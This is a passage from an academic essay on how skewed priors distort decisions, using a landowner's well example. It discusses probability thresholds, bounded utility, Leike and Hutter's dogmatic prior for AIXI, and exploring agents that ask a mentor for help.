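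Splitting the good outcome has the opposite effect. Suppose the landowner divides the working well into 10,000 versions according to how much water it yields, each with a probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁵. Every version now falls below the threshold, so the landowner deletes them all, leaves B undivided, rescales, and becomes certain of disaster. The skewed prior was already a problem when B had a probability of 0.05, and describing the water more precisely raises that probability to 1.

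Tail discounting avoids this. However finely the landowner divides B, its versions all sit at the bad end of the ranking, and cutting 10⁻⁴ from that end removes only two of the thousand. The other 998 still add up to 0.0499. So the version of the rule that still works after splitting also leaves almost all of the skewed prior's weight in place. It has to, because the arithmetic would be the same if the 0.05 were correct.

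Barrington argues that even a carefully chosen threshold can give different verdicts depending on how the outcomes are described. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each have a duty never to kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile with a 0.004 chance of going astray. The threshold for ignoring a risk is 0.003. Boris's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101, and the probability of hitting each is 0.002. Boris must not fire because his risk is above the threshold, but Doris may because each of her two risks is below it.

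The argument assumes only that the threshold applies to each state separately and that 99 deaths and 101 deaths belong to different states. A defender can drop the first assumption by lowering the threshold when there are more states, which would also forbid Doris from firing. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, whose missile goes astray with a probability just under 0.003, so he may fire. Suppose Morris will also receive a prize if the test succeeds, drawn from so many different prizes that each successful state falls below the threshold too. Lowering the threshold enough to count those states means counting the accident as well, so Morris may no longer fire, even though the only change is the addition of a free prize.

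### Objections to ignoring what lies below the threshold

Even a threshold with an agreed list of states discards information that people need, as Barrington shows with three more cases. In one, a clinician who may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000 must choose between two vaccine doses. The ordinary dose has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. The other contains a chemical that turns it pink and raises that chance to 1 in 1 million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the safer dose.

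A defender could place the threshold between the two risks, so that the clinician ranks the ordinary dose first, no vaccination second and the pink dose last. But suppose a new blue dose arrives that is ten times safer than the ordinary one. The threshold then has to move down to separate blue from ordinary, and the ordinary dose, like the pink one, now counts as too dangerous to use. Adding the blue dose has reversed the clinician's preference between the ordinary dose and no vaccination.

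A threshold rule ignores a small probability however bad the outcome is. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work is small enough to ignore, it is still small enough to ignore when the car is wired to set off the world's nuclear weapons on impact. Monton and others have proposed adding a dominance rule, under which a person never picks an option that is worse in some state and better in none. This rules out choosing the wired car over an ordinary one. Barrington responds with a case the dominance rule doesn't settle, in which a doctor chooses between two brain implants for depression. Each has a 0.002 chance of paralyzing the patient, in which case one implant still cures the depression and the other doesn't. Otherwise, each works in a different half of patients. Neither dominates, because each is better for some patients, and a doctor who ignores the 0.002 will be indifferent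 between them.

Breaking ties by comparing the options' full expected utilities would work better than a dominance rule, at least if paralysis has a finite disutility. But this applies only to exact ties. If the pink vaccine cost the clinic a cent less, the clinic would choose it without considering the risk of death.

Barrington's last case shows how ignoring a small chance when making one choice can affect another. You have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is home, which is one random night a year, and you may ignore chances below 1 in 350. You therefore ignore the 1 in 365 chance that your housemate is home tonight and decide to play. A billionaire then offers you a billion dollars if your housemate is home, in return for a penny if not. This is a very good bet, but you must turn it down because you have set the chance of winning to zero. Defenders of thresholds might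 use a different one for each act, keeping the 1 in 365 chance for the bet and ignoring it for the trumpet. Barrington then combines the two acts by making the bet part of playing a gold trumpet, and no single threshold gives the right answer.

Likewise, in the well example, a landowner who ignores the danger to the town's aquifer because its probability falls below the threshold has no reason to buy insurance against it, even for a penny.

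Kosonen finds that the cruder versions of this approach violate dominance principles. Tail discounting and stochastic discounting, which ignores improbable jumps to more extreme levels of utility, avoid this but violate the axiom of Independence. Under that axiom, if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a chance p of X to the same chance p of Y, when the two gambles are otherwise identical.

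A simple violation arises with a cut of 10⁻⁴ from each tail. X is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million units of utility, and Y is 10 units for certain. After the cut, X still offers the million with a probability of about 0.0009, so it is worth about 900 units and is better than Y. Now suppose you get X or Y only if you draw the one red ball from an urn of 100. X's chance of the million drops to 1 in 100,000, and the cut removes it. Y still offers 10 units with a probability of about 0.0099. You therefore prefer Y before the draw but switch to X if the ball is red.

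Someone can exploit this. You hold the ticket for X, and before the draw you pay a small fee to exchange it for Y. If the ball is red, you pay again to change back, so you have paid twice for the ticket you started with. If it isn't red, you have lost the first fee. A person who looks ahead will foresee this, so the full argument needs more care, but the preference does change.

Smith and Monton answered an earlier objection about repeated gambles by saying that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Kosonen argues that this reply can't be used against a money pump that exploits a violation of Independence. Another response is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Kosonen thinks combining this with discounting also has untenable results. I find the money pump less damaging than the vaccine case, since most people will never meet someone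 who would exploit them this way, but doctors compare small risks every day.

### Dilemmas for any version of the rule

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that these problems extend beyond particular versions of discounting. The argument starts from gambles like Pruss's lottery, in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored, so a defender of discounting needs a procedure for telling which small probabilities matter. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure will either produce fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected utility theory or lead to circular preferences. Cibinel adds that a threshold that varies with context would also have one of these faults.

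The well example shows how tail discounting can be fanatical. If B stays at 0.05 and the loss rises to a trillion units, the landowner will pay up to about 1,000 units for a device that lowers the probability of disaster by one in a billion, just as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would. This happens because tail discounting leaves almost all of B's weight in place and ignores none of the device's tiny effect. Tail discounting protects people from huge stakes only while the probability of the huge outcome is itself tiny, and the skewed prior removes that protection by giving B a weight of 0.05.

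A rule that ignored small *changes* in probability would refuse the device, but it leads to circular preferences. For example, there might be 20,000 equally likely states, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Each step adds one unit of value in every state and subtracts 20,000 units in a single state, a different one each time. Someone who ignores anything with a probability below 10⁻⁴ regards every step as an improvement. But after 20,000 steps, each state has gained and lost 20,000 units, so the person is back at the beginning.

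The defender's best reply to Cibinel may be to accept the circles, which a low threshold can make very long, or to treat the rule as a rough guide instead of a theory. Cibinel is more pessimistic, concluding that without a general framework that vindicates discounting, we must either accept fanaticism or doubt that a normative theory of decision is possible.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use the devil's offers of ever longer life at slightly worse odds to prove that any theory of risky choice is reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unwelcome. A reckless theory is fanatical. A timid theory sometimes refuses a slight fall in probability, however large the prize offered in return. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

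The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid. For such a theory, a bigger prize can make each slight fall in probability worthwhile, and a finite number of these steps leads from certainty to any probability you like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

Simple thresholds are timid, because no prize, however large, can make up for its probability falling from just above the threshold t to just below it. Beckstead and Thomas think the equivalent of timidity for harms is, if anything, harder to accept. With t = 10⁻⁴, a landowner who uses such a threshold would prefer a 0.000099 chance of a disaster of any size to a 0.000101 chance of a moderate one.

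In these arguments, as in the wider debate about fanaticism, the probabilities are given, so "ruin with probability 0.05" is part of the description of the well. A rule could withstand every objection in this literature and still lead the landowner not to drill.

### Ignoring what would need explaining

Since the skewed prior corrupts the probabilities, it seems promising to decide what to ignore on some other basis. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposes using abnormality. (He is not the N. J. J. Smith who defends probability thresholds.) A possibility is abnormal, in his sense, to the extent that it would require more explanation than its negation, given the evidence. Each state S gets an abnormality score, which is zero, a positive whole number or infinity, and states that score above a threshold drop out. The value of an act A is then

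the sum of Pr(S | N) × u(A, S) over all states S

where u(A, S) is the utility of A in state S, and N is the claim that none of the excluded states is the true one.

Smith's motivating case is a choice between two grocery shops. The road to one of them runs past some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car and setting off a nuclear war. In an expected-utility calculation, this added risk could outweigh the prices and the distance. Smith thinks a shopper can ignore it because a drive to the shops that ended in nuclear war would need a great deal of explaining.

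Unlike every version so far, this rule can exclude B from the calculation even at a weight of 0.05, depending on the landowner's evidence. Smith discusses radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, usually in tiny amounts. Knowing that the average is low doesn't make a high reading abnormal, because some samples are bound to be above average. But if thorough tests of the materials had found nothing, a high level would be abnormal, because we would have to explain how the tests missed it.

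The survey records are evidence of the first kind. If one well in a million goes wrong, some well has to be that one, and no explanation is needed if it is this one. So although the records show that 0.05 is far too high, they don't give the landowner grounds to exclude B. A clear seismic test might, because if B were true, we would have to explain why the test was misleading. But the undetectable version of B predicts a clear test, so it leaves nothing to explain. To exclude that version, the landowner would have to argue that thin clay over pressurized salt water is peculiar enough by itself to need an explanation.

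Abnormality can also exclude serious risks. Suppose 0.05 is the correct prior, because one well in twenty in the district leaks, and a single seismic test comes back clear. The weight on B falls to about 0.5%, and drilling still has an expected utility of −4.24. If one misleading test makes B abnormal, the landowner may drill under Smith's rule. Smith accepts that people may sometimes ignore extremely severe possibilities, and he would presumably point out that the landowner can set a more demanding threshold.

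Under Smith's theory, a person may rationally choose either by the abnormality rule or by ordinary expected utility. A landowner with the skewed prior who refuses to drill is therefore doing nothing wrong by his standards, even if B is thoroughly abnormal. To answer the dominance objection, Smith breaks ties by comparing ordinary expected utilities, which would also help the clinician with the pink vaccine.

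### Ignoring the outlandish

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, starts from a similar thought and runs into a difficulty that matters for skewed priors. He compares two requests for pocket change. A shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, many people would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but unlike the spell, it fits our picture of the world.

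Kaczmarek first suggests ignoring any possibility that lies far enough from one's best model of how the world works. This fails when a person is unsure which model is right. Suppose I have built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and I give each theory a probability of one half. The disaster has a distance of 1 on the first theory and 100 on the second, an average of 50.5. An average that high could lead me to ignore the disaster, even though it would be wrong to switch on the device.

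Averaging distances can even lead a person to rely on a model they hardly believe. In another of Kaczmarek's examples, someone gives two models a probability of 0.49 each and a third 0.02. Each model favors a different event. The third model's event is moderately far away under the first two models, while the first model's event is very far away under the second, and vice versa. With a cut-off at 100, the person ignores the first two events, whose average distances are about 102, and treats the third as certain because its average distance is about 98.

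Kaczmarek concludes that credence must count after all. In his final version, an outcome is outlandish only if it occurs solely in models that a person scarcely believes and that together receive a tiny share of their credence. This handles the garage device correctly. But a landowner who gives B a weight of 0.05 believes it too much for it to count as outlandish, so B stays in the calculation.

His first version might have excluded a B that involved magic, regardless of its prior probability. It would have kept the actual B, because thin clay and salt water break no laws of nature. The revision keeps people from dismissing theories they have good reason to take seriously, but it also protects theories they take seriously for no reason. To treat the two differently, the rule would have to depend on the grounds for a person's credence as well as its size.

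### Rounding to what the evidence can distinguish

Rethink Priorities comes closest to doing that. Its defense of rounding down distinguishes known chances, such as the 1 in 38 chance that a fair roulette wheel stops at 12, from doubt about which model of the world is true. Known chances can be precise even when they are tiny, but doubt about models usually isn't precise. The available evidence may be too coarse to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, just as a ruler marked in centimeters is too coarse to distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm. If the evidence only places a probability within ε of some value, a person may treat everything in that range alike, and for a very low probability the range will often include zero.

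This bases the threshold on how fine the evidence is rather than on taste. It also draws on Monton's point that people can't assign well-considered, precise probabilities across the immense space of remote possibilities. Monton adds that we should prefer decisions that a tiny change in our probabilities would not overturn. That doesn't help the landowner, because the weight on B would have to fall about fiftyfold before drilling became the better choice.

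The survey records give the landowner enough evidence to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁶ from 0.05 for B, and they support 10⁻⁶. The landowner should therefore replace the prior rather than round it down. Rounding smooths out small differences around the number a person already has, and the difference between 0.05 and 10⁻⁶ isn't small.

If nobody has surveyed similar rock and no instrument can detect the flaw, the evidence may not distinguish a probability of 0.05 from zero. The landowner could then round B down to zero despite its large weight, and in this case a small-probability rule would remove a hypothesis that a skewed prior has inflated. But the evidence would be just as lacking if the true danger were 5%, so the landowner could not tell whether the rule had removed an inflated hypothesis or a real danger.

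Rethink Priorities recognizes the risk and makes an exception when there is only one improbable event to consider and one mistake would be much worse than the other. Suppose we know only that a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Wrongly rounding it down could mean losing the planet, while wrongly rounding it up would waste the price of a missile. In this case, Rethink Priorities recommends acting on a higher probability. It finds rounding down more acceptable when other improbable events count against acting, such as terrorists stealing the missile and using it to steer the asteroid toward Earth.

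The well case is lopsided in this way, because wrongly ignoring B loses the landowner 1,000 and wrongly heeding it loses 1. Under the exception, the landowner should therefore keep B. But if the landowner had also heard the rival story about relieving a dangerous pressure, each option would carry a speculative danger, and the landowner could round both dangers down and drill. The choice would again depend on which neighbors had happened to visit.

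## Bounded utility and the dogmatic prior

A probability threshold doesn't remove the landowner's fear of salt water because a weight of 0.05 is too large to ignore. A bound on utility limits the size of the loss instead, so it can reduce a hypothesis's influence at any weight. But the bound has to be very tight to change the landowner's decision, and a sufficiently skewed prior can make any bound ineffective. In an extreme case, Leike and Hutter prove that an agent whose rewards are always between 0 and 1 can have a prior that keeps it in one poor routine forever.

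### How tight the bound must be

If every outcome's utility lies between −M and M, a hypothesis with weight w can raise or lower an action's expected utility by at most wM.

For the well, suppose that a ruined aquifer counts as the worst possible outcome, with a utility of −M. Putting M in place of the loss in the break-even calculation, with g as the gain from a good well, shows that B still decides the matter whenever

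wM > (1 − w)g

Dividing both sides by w gives M > g × (1 − w)/w, where (1 − w)/w is the odds against B. Since g is 1, the landowner drills only if the cap on losses is lower than the odds against B.

| Weight on B | The landowner drills if the cap is below |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

In the Pascal's mugging version of the well, where B has a weight of 10⁻⁶ and the loss is 10 million, capping losses at 100,000 is enough to raise the expected utility of drilling from about −9 to about +0.9. Under the skewed prior, the cap has to fall below 19 before the landowner drills. A cap of 1,000 changes nothing, because the loss is already 1,000. A cap of 100 cuts the loss tenfold, but drilling still has an expected utility of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05.

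Limiting how bad outcomes can be doesn't solve the problem by itself. The landowner's utilities were already bounded, since the only three outcomes are worth −1,000, 0 and 1. Adding 1,000 to each and dividing by 1,001 puts a ruined aquifer at 0, no well at about 0.999 and a working well at 1. Drilling is then worth 0.95, less than having no well, so the landowner still doesn't drill. A cap helps only if it compresses the scale so that a ruined aquifer is no longer a thousand times as bad as a working well is good. Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that even in cases with tiny probabilities, a very high cap can leave verdicts that seem fanatical.

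### What a low cap costs

If the landowner caps losses at 18, drilling is worth 0.95 − 0.9 = +0.05, so the landowner drills, which is the right choice given the survey records. But, like a probability threshold above 0.05, this cap would also lead landowners to drill in a district where salt water really does ruin one well in twenty.

A flat cap also makes every loss above 18 equally bad, whether the salt water ruins one farm's aquifer or a whole country's. A smooth curve avoids these ties. For example, a loss of L could count as 18L/(L + 18), which keeps rising with L but never reaches 18. A loss of 1,000 then counts as about 17.7 and a loss of 10 million as just under 18, a difference of 0.32, while a working well is still worth 1. So the landowner would rather take a coin toss where heads means losing 10 million and tails means getting a working well than one where heads means losing 1,000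 and tails means getting nothing.

Kosonen objects to bounded theories with cases such as a choice between two coin flips. The first creates a large number of unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. The second creates far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. The second option can be better close to the lower bound, because the additional unhappy lives hardly count there and the extra lollipop can outweigh them. Similarly, the risk of one more headache can outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of additional happy lives close to the upper bound.

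The value of the past can also affect which option a bounded theory prefers. Suppose humanity's past was probably great, and that if it was, the value of the world is already near the upper bound. One option creates very many happy lives if the past was great, and the other creates a few if it was mediocre. The theory can prefer the second option, although it offers a smaller chance of a smaller benefit.

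Kosonen's most formal objection concerns total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Total well-being might have no limit, so a total utilitarian who wants bounded utilities has to convert it with a function that levels off. Suppose the function is x/(x + 1) and only Alice's well-being is at stake. A safe option gives her a well-being of 1. A risky option gives her 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 1.05. If Alice's interests depend on the average, the risky option is better for her. But the safe option has a utility of 0.5 and the risky one an expected utility of about 0.47, so the safe option ranks higher even though it is worse for the only person affected.

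This violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Ignoring small probabilities violates the same principle, so Kosonen doesn't treat the violation as a reason to prefer probability thresholds.

Defenders can blunt most of these cases by setting the bound very high. The odd trades appear close to the bound, and if it were equivalent to a trillion lives, few people would ever get near it. The landowner can't use this defense because, with a cap of 18 on the smooth curve, one ruined aquifer is already 98% as bad as anything could be.

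### The case for having some bound

The main argument for bounded utility comes from the axioms that support expected utility theory. Under one of them, Continuity, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Kosonen explains how unbounded utility can violate this axiom. Suppose there is an endless list of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, and a gamble gives the first with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, and so on. As in the St. Petersburg game, the gamble's expected utility is infinite. A mixture that gives a tiny chance of this gamble and otherwise something dull, Z, also has infinite expected utility, however tiny the chance. Every such mixture is therefore better than any finite Y, whereas Continuity requires at least one to be worse than Y.

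Another argument uses a series of bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an agent with unbounded utility who should accept each of infinitely many bets, because each has an expected utility of 1, yet who always loses by taking them all. A coin is enough to construct an example. Someone tosses it until it lands on heads, and the bets are as follows:

| Bet | Cost | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if heads comes on toss 1 | 6 if heads comes on toss 2 |
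| 2 | 7 if heads comes on toss 2 | 22 if heads comes on toss 3 |
| 3 | 23 if heads comes on toss 3 | 62 if heads comes on toss 4 |

The later bets follow the same pattern. Bet 1 has an expected utility of −½ + 6/4 = 1, and so does every other bet. But if heads comes on the second toss, the agent wins 6 and loses 7, and if it comes on the third, the agent wins 22 and loses 23. Whenever heads comes, the agent ends up one unit worse off. This requires stakes that keep growing, so a bound on utility prevents it. According to *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an agent could also escape by assigning all its probability to finitely many outcomes, but forming beliefs that way would be unreasonable. A skeptic might reply that no casino could offer these bets.

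Both arguments give some reason to accept a bound, but a bound of 10¹⁰⁰ satisfies them as well as a bound of 18 does. The landowner could justify a bound below 19 only by pointing out that it leads to drilling, and anyone who already knew that drilling was right could correct the 0.05 instead. A bound of 18 would also fail against a worse prior, because B determines the choice once its weight exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%.

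### AIXI

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent of this kind. Its hypotheses are environments, which are computable rules that give the probability of each observation and reward after any sequence of actions. It starts with a version of Solomonoff's prior that gives simpler environments more weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

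No computer can run AIXI exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* as a formal gold standard for general AI, intended to have almost no adjustable parameters. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when the expectation is calculated with AIXI's own prior. Another agent may do much better in any single environment.

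Leike and Hutter assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Its value is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These limits prevent anyone from tempting or threatening the agent with an enormous payoff, and they rule out the divergent sums that de Blanc found.

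### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove that a prior can still make AIXI follow almost any policy. For any computable policy π, however bad, and any positive number ε, there is a prior under which AIXI's only optimal action is the one π recommends, as long as AIXI has followed π so far and the expected future reward from continuing is above ε. They call this the dogmatic prior because AIXI follows π as if it were an ideology, to avoid going to "hell", a state in which it never receives reward again.

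Let ξ be the ordinary mixture, the average of all the environments weighted by an ordinary universal prior. (A prior is universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight.) The proof constructs a special environment, ν. While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 from that step on, forever. A program can approximate ν in the way the theory requires, because it can do so for ξ and can compute π. So ν is one of the environments that AIXI has to consider anyway, and the dogmatic prior merely gives it more weight:

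ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. The new mixture still gives every environment a positive weight, because ξ does. Take any history in which the agent has always followed π, and suppose that continuing to follow π has a value v > ε under ξ.

1. The history was equally probable under ν and ξ. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the weights ½ and ε/2 by the same number, and their ratio stays at 1 to ε. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) on ν and ε/(1 + ε) on ξ. They are the same after one step as after a billion.
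2. Following π has the value v under both ν and ξ, since the two agree as long as the agent conforms. Its value under the new mixture is therefore also v, which is greater than ε.
3. Departing from π has a value of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its value under the new mixture is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
4. Following π is worth more than ε and departing is worth less, so the agent follows π.

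With ε = 0.1, ν starts with a weight of 0.5 and ξ with 0.05. After any history of following π, their weights are 10/11 and 1/11. Suppose that π earns 0.2 per step, and that according to ξ the agent could earn 1 per step forever by doing something else. Following π is then worth 0.2, and departing from it is worth 1/11 × 1, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore follows π forever and gets a fifth of the reward it could have had. It would depart only if it came to expect less than about 0.09 from π.

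The weights never change, for the same reason that clear tests don't affect the undetectable version of B. Narrowing the range of rewards doesn't help either. If following π still pays more than the worst possible reward, one can choose an ε small enough to fit in the gap, and the proof works as before.

π can be any computable policy, including "do nothing." Leike and Hutter also consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that predicts only every third bit correctly earns an average of 1/3, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it, although random guessing would earn an average of 1/2.

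An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at this task. When it has learned the pattern and π is about to guess wrong, it expects no reward from following π, so it tries the other answer and finds that no punishment follows. AIXI normally looks further ahead, and it keeps following π because it expects rewards from π's later correct guesses.

A low score on a measure of intelligence is not enough to rule out the dogmatic prior, because the score depends on the measure's own prior. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on this measure. But an agent that does nothing can score within ε of the maximum if the measure's prior is chosen suitably.

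Another criterion, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets it, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever once their actions differ.

### Why prediction is safer than action

Solomonoff's prior has a guarantee that seems to rule out this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem behind it. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and this length differs between any two universal machines by at most a constant. Each machine can run the other's programs if it first reads a compiler, which has a fixed length.

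Leike and Hutter explain that when the data follow a definite computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the data's complexity. Changing the reference machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors, however long the data continue.

Someone who predicts the next bit sees that bit whether or not the prediction was right, so every mistake reduces the weight of the hypotheses that caused it. An agent, however, sees only what follows from the action it took. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly. In the example with ε = 0.1, its expectation of 0.2 per step from π is accurate. It is wrong only about what would happen if it departed from π, and it never discovers this error because it never departs. Similarly, a landowner who never drills can correctly predict what happens without drilling, but doesn't learn what drilling would yield.

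For this reason, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can't have a guarantee like the one for prediction. Prior odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis, a skew of about 3.3 bits, might lead a forecaster to make a few extra errors, but the same odds in favor of ν can permanently reduce AIXI's reward by 80%.

The problem goes away in a class of ergodic environments. In an ergodic environment the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If every hypothesis is an ergodic environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent plans further and further ahead, its performance converges to the best possible. A hypothesis like ν isn't in this class, because an agent that enters its hell can never leave.

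### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior makes every action look equally good. In a one-step version for the well, the landowner would believe that a hidden coin toss decides whether each choice has its own consequences or those of the alternative. "Drill" and "don't drill" would then both have an expected utility of half of −49.05, or about −24.5, and the landowner would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

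For AIXI, the construction assumes a finite lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. The new reference machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to reverse. Every pattern of reversals gets the same weight. The agent therefore expects the same distribution of rewards whatever it does, and its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Bounding utility would not change this, because all actions have the same expected utility.

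### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine except to prove a theorem. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in both proofs are unnatural, and they hope their results will help in the search for a natural one. But they know of no successful definition of "natural." Markus Müller tried to define it in 2010 by weighting each machine according to how easily other machines can simulate it. His approach required the weights to settle into a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

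Another proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can both simulate it and be simulated by it using short compilers. This should limit how much bias a machine can introduce, but someone still has to pick the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter's figures for compiler lengths suggest that this test would exclude the indifference prior much more easily than the dogmatic prior. Running the ordinary machine on the indifference machine takes up to m extra bits, or up to a million for a lifetime of a million steps. Running it on the dogmatic machine takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits when ε is 0.1. The length needed to run the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one depends mainly on the complexity of the ordinary machine, π and ε, so a simple policy such as "do nothing" adds very little. A rule strict enough to exclude a difference of 4 bits would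 exclude almost every machine except the reference machine.

The objection limits what follows from the theorem. Leike and Hutter prove that such priors exist, which gives no reason to expect that an ordinary choice of machine would produce one. They do refute the idea that an agent must behave sensibly if it updates correctly, gives every hypothesis some weight and has bounded rewards. People can also acquire a prior like this without designing it, as the landowner did by listening to a neighbor.

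### Exploration and its price

AIXI tries an unfamiliar action only when it expects to gain more than it loses, and the dogmatic prior makes the expected loss too large. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to this lack of exploration and suggest making the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains one way to do this, called Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random, using its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were certainly the real one. Then it picks again and acts on the new choice for longer. The weight on the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps returning to it and testing the actions that would be best in it.

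In the example with ε = 0.1, the agent has a 1 in 11 chance each period of picking an ordinary environment instead of ν. If departing from π is best in the ordinary environments, the chance that the agent still hasn't departed after 50 periods is below 1%. A single positive reward after a departure refutes ν, because such a reward has probability zero under ν.

Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the optimal policy. Meulemans and colleagues still name Thompson sampling as a way to reduce AIXI's problems with bad priors.

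Other agents explore to learn. A knowledge-seeking agent chooses the actions it expects to change its beliefs the most. The agent BayesExp does this for a stretch whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise pursues reward. A related agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. Both are well suited to testing the dogmatic prior, since a single departure from π would show whether ν is true.

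For the landowner, exploring means drilling. Under Thompson sampling, a landowner who gives B a weight of 0.05 has a 95% chance of picking the ordinary-well hypothesis and drilling at once. A landowner who put knowledge first would also drill, because nothing else can test the undetectable version of B. Drilling is fine if the records are right, but neither decision depends on the size of the loss, so the landowner would be just as likely to drill if the loss were a trillion. In a district where 0.05 is the correct weight, Thompson sampling has an expected utility of 0.95 × −49.05, or about −46.6.

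The guarantees for exploring agents do not rule out such disasters. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value still achievable from its current position. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and Hutter raise the same worry, and add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely costly or dangerous.

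Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with an asymptotically optimal agent, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible, with probability 1. They assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent then has to keep trying everything, because any untested course of action might turn out to be the best. If some course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, and the opportunity keeps coming back, the agent will eventually be destroyed. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call an agent in the second state incapacitated, since an advanced agent would have to lose a great deal of its power to reach that point.

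Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but the agent can't tell which is which. Trying either action risks permanently low rewards, while trying neither gives up the chance of permanently high ones. They observe that nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any error. Leike's own result also relies on this assumption. It shows that Thompson sampling keeps its average reward per step close to the optimal policy's in the long run if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

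Both groups propose that the agent ask someone who knows better. Cohen and colleagues design an agent that hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from it. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks. Plaut and colleagues design an agent that asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has met before, and assumes that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that its average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero over time, even when some errors are irreparable and the number of possible situations is infinite.

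The landowner's mentor could be a driller who has worked in this kind of rock for decades. The driller's experience would lead the landowner to drill, as the survey records should have done already. But the guarantees compare the agent only with its mentor. A driller who had heard the salt water story and also gave it a weight of 0.05 would advise against drilling, and the landowner would learn not to drill.

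## Leverage penalties and other changes to the prior

Thresholds and bounds change only how a person acts on their probabilities, while the leverage penalty changes the probabilities themselves. The penalty therefore looks better suited to a prior that is wrong. It gets the landowner to drill in one version of the well example, but only because of how many people would share the loss.

### Hanson's argument

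Hanson's reasoning starts from how rare positions of great influence must be, and *Pascal's Muggle* reconstructs it by counting. Suppose that, in a population of X people, someone is responsible for another person's fate only if at most ten people's decisions settle it, and that this can happen at most ten times per person. Each person then has at most 10 × 10 = 100 others responsible for them, so the population has at most 100X such relations. Anyone responsible for all X people accounts for X of these, so at most 100 people can hold that position, and a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

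Let w be the base weight of a hypothesis, meaning its probability before the penalty, and suppose it says that one agent's choice will gain or lose u units for each of X people. At Hanson's limit, the expected stake is

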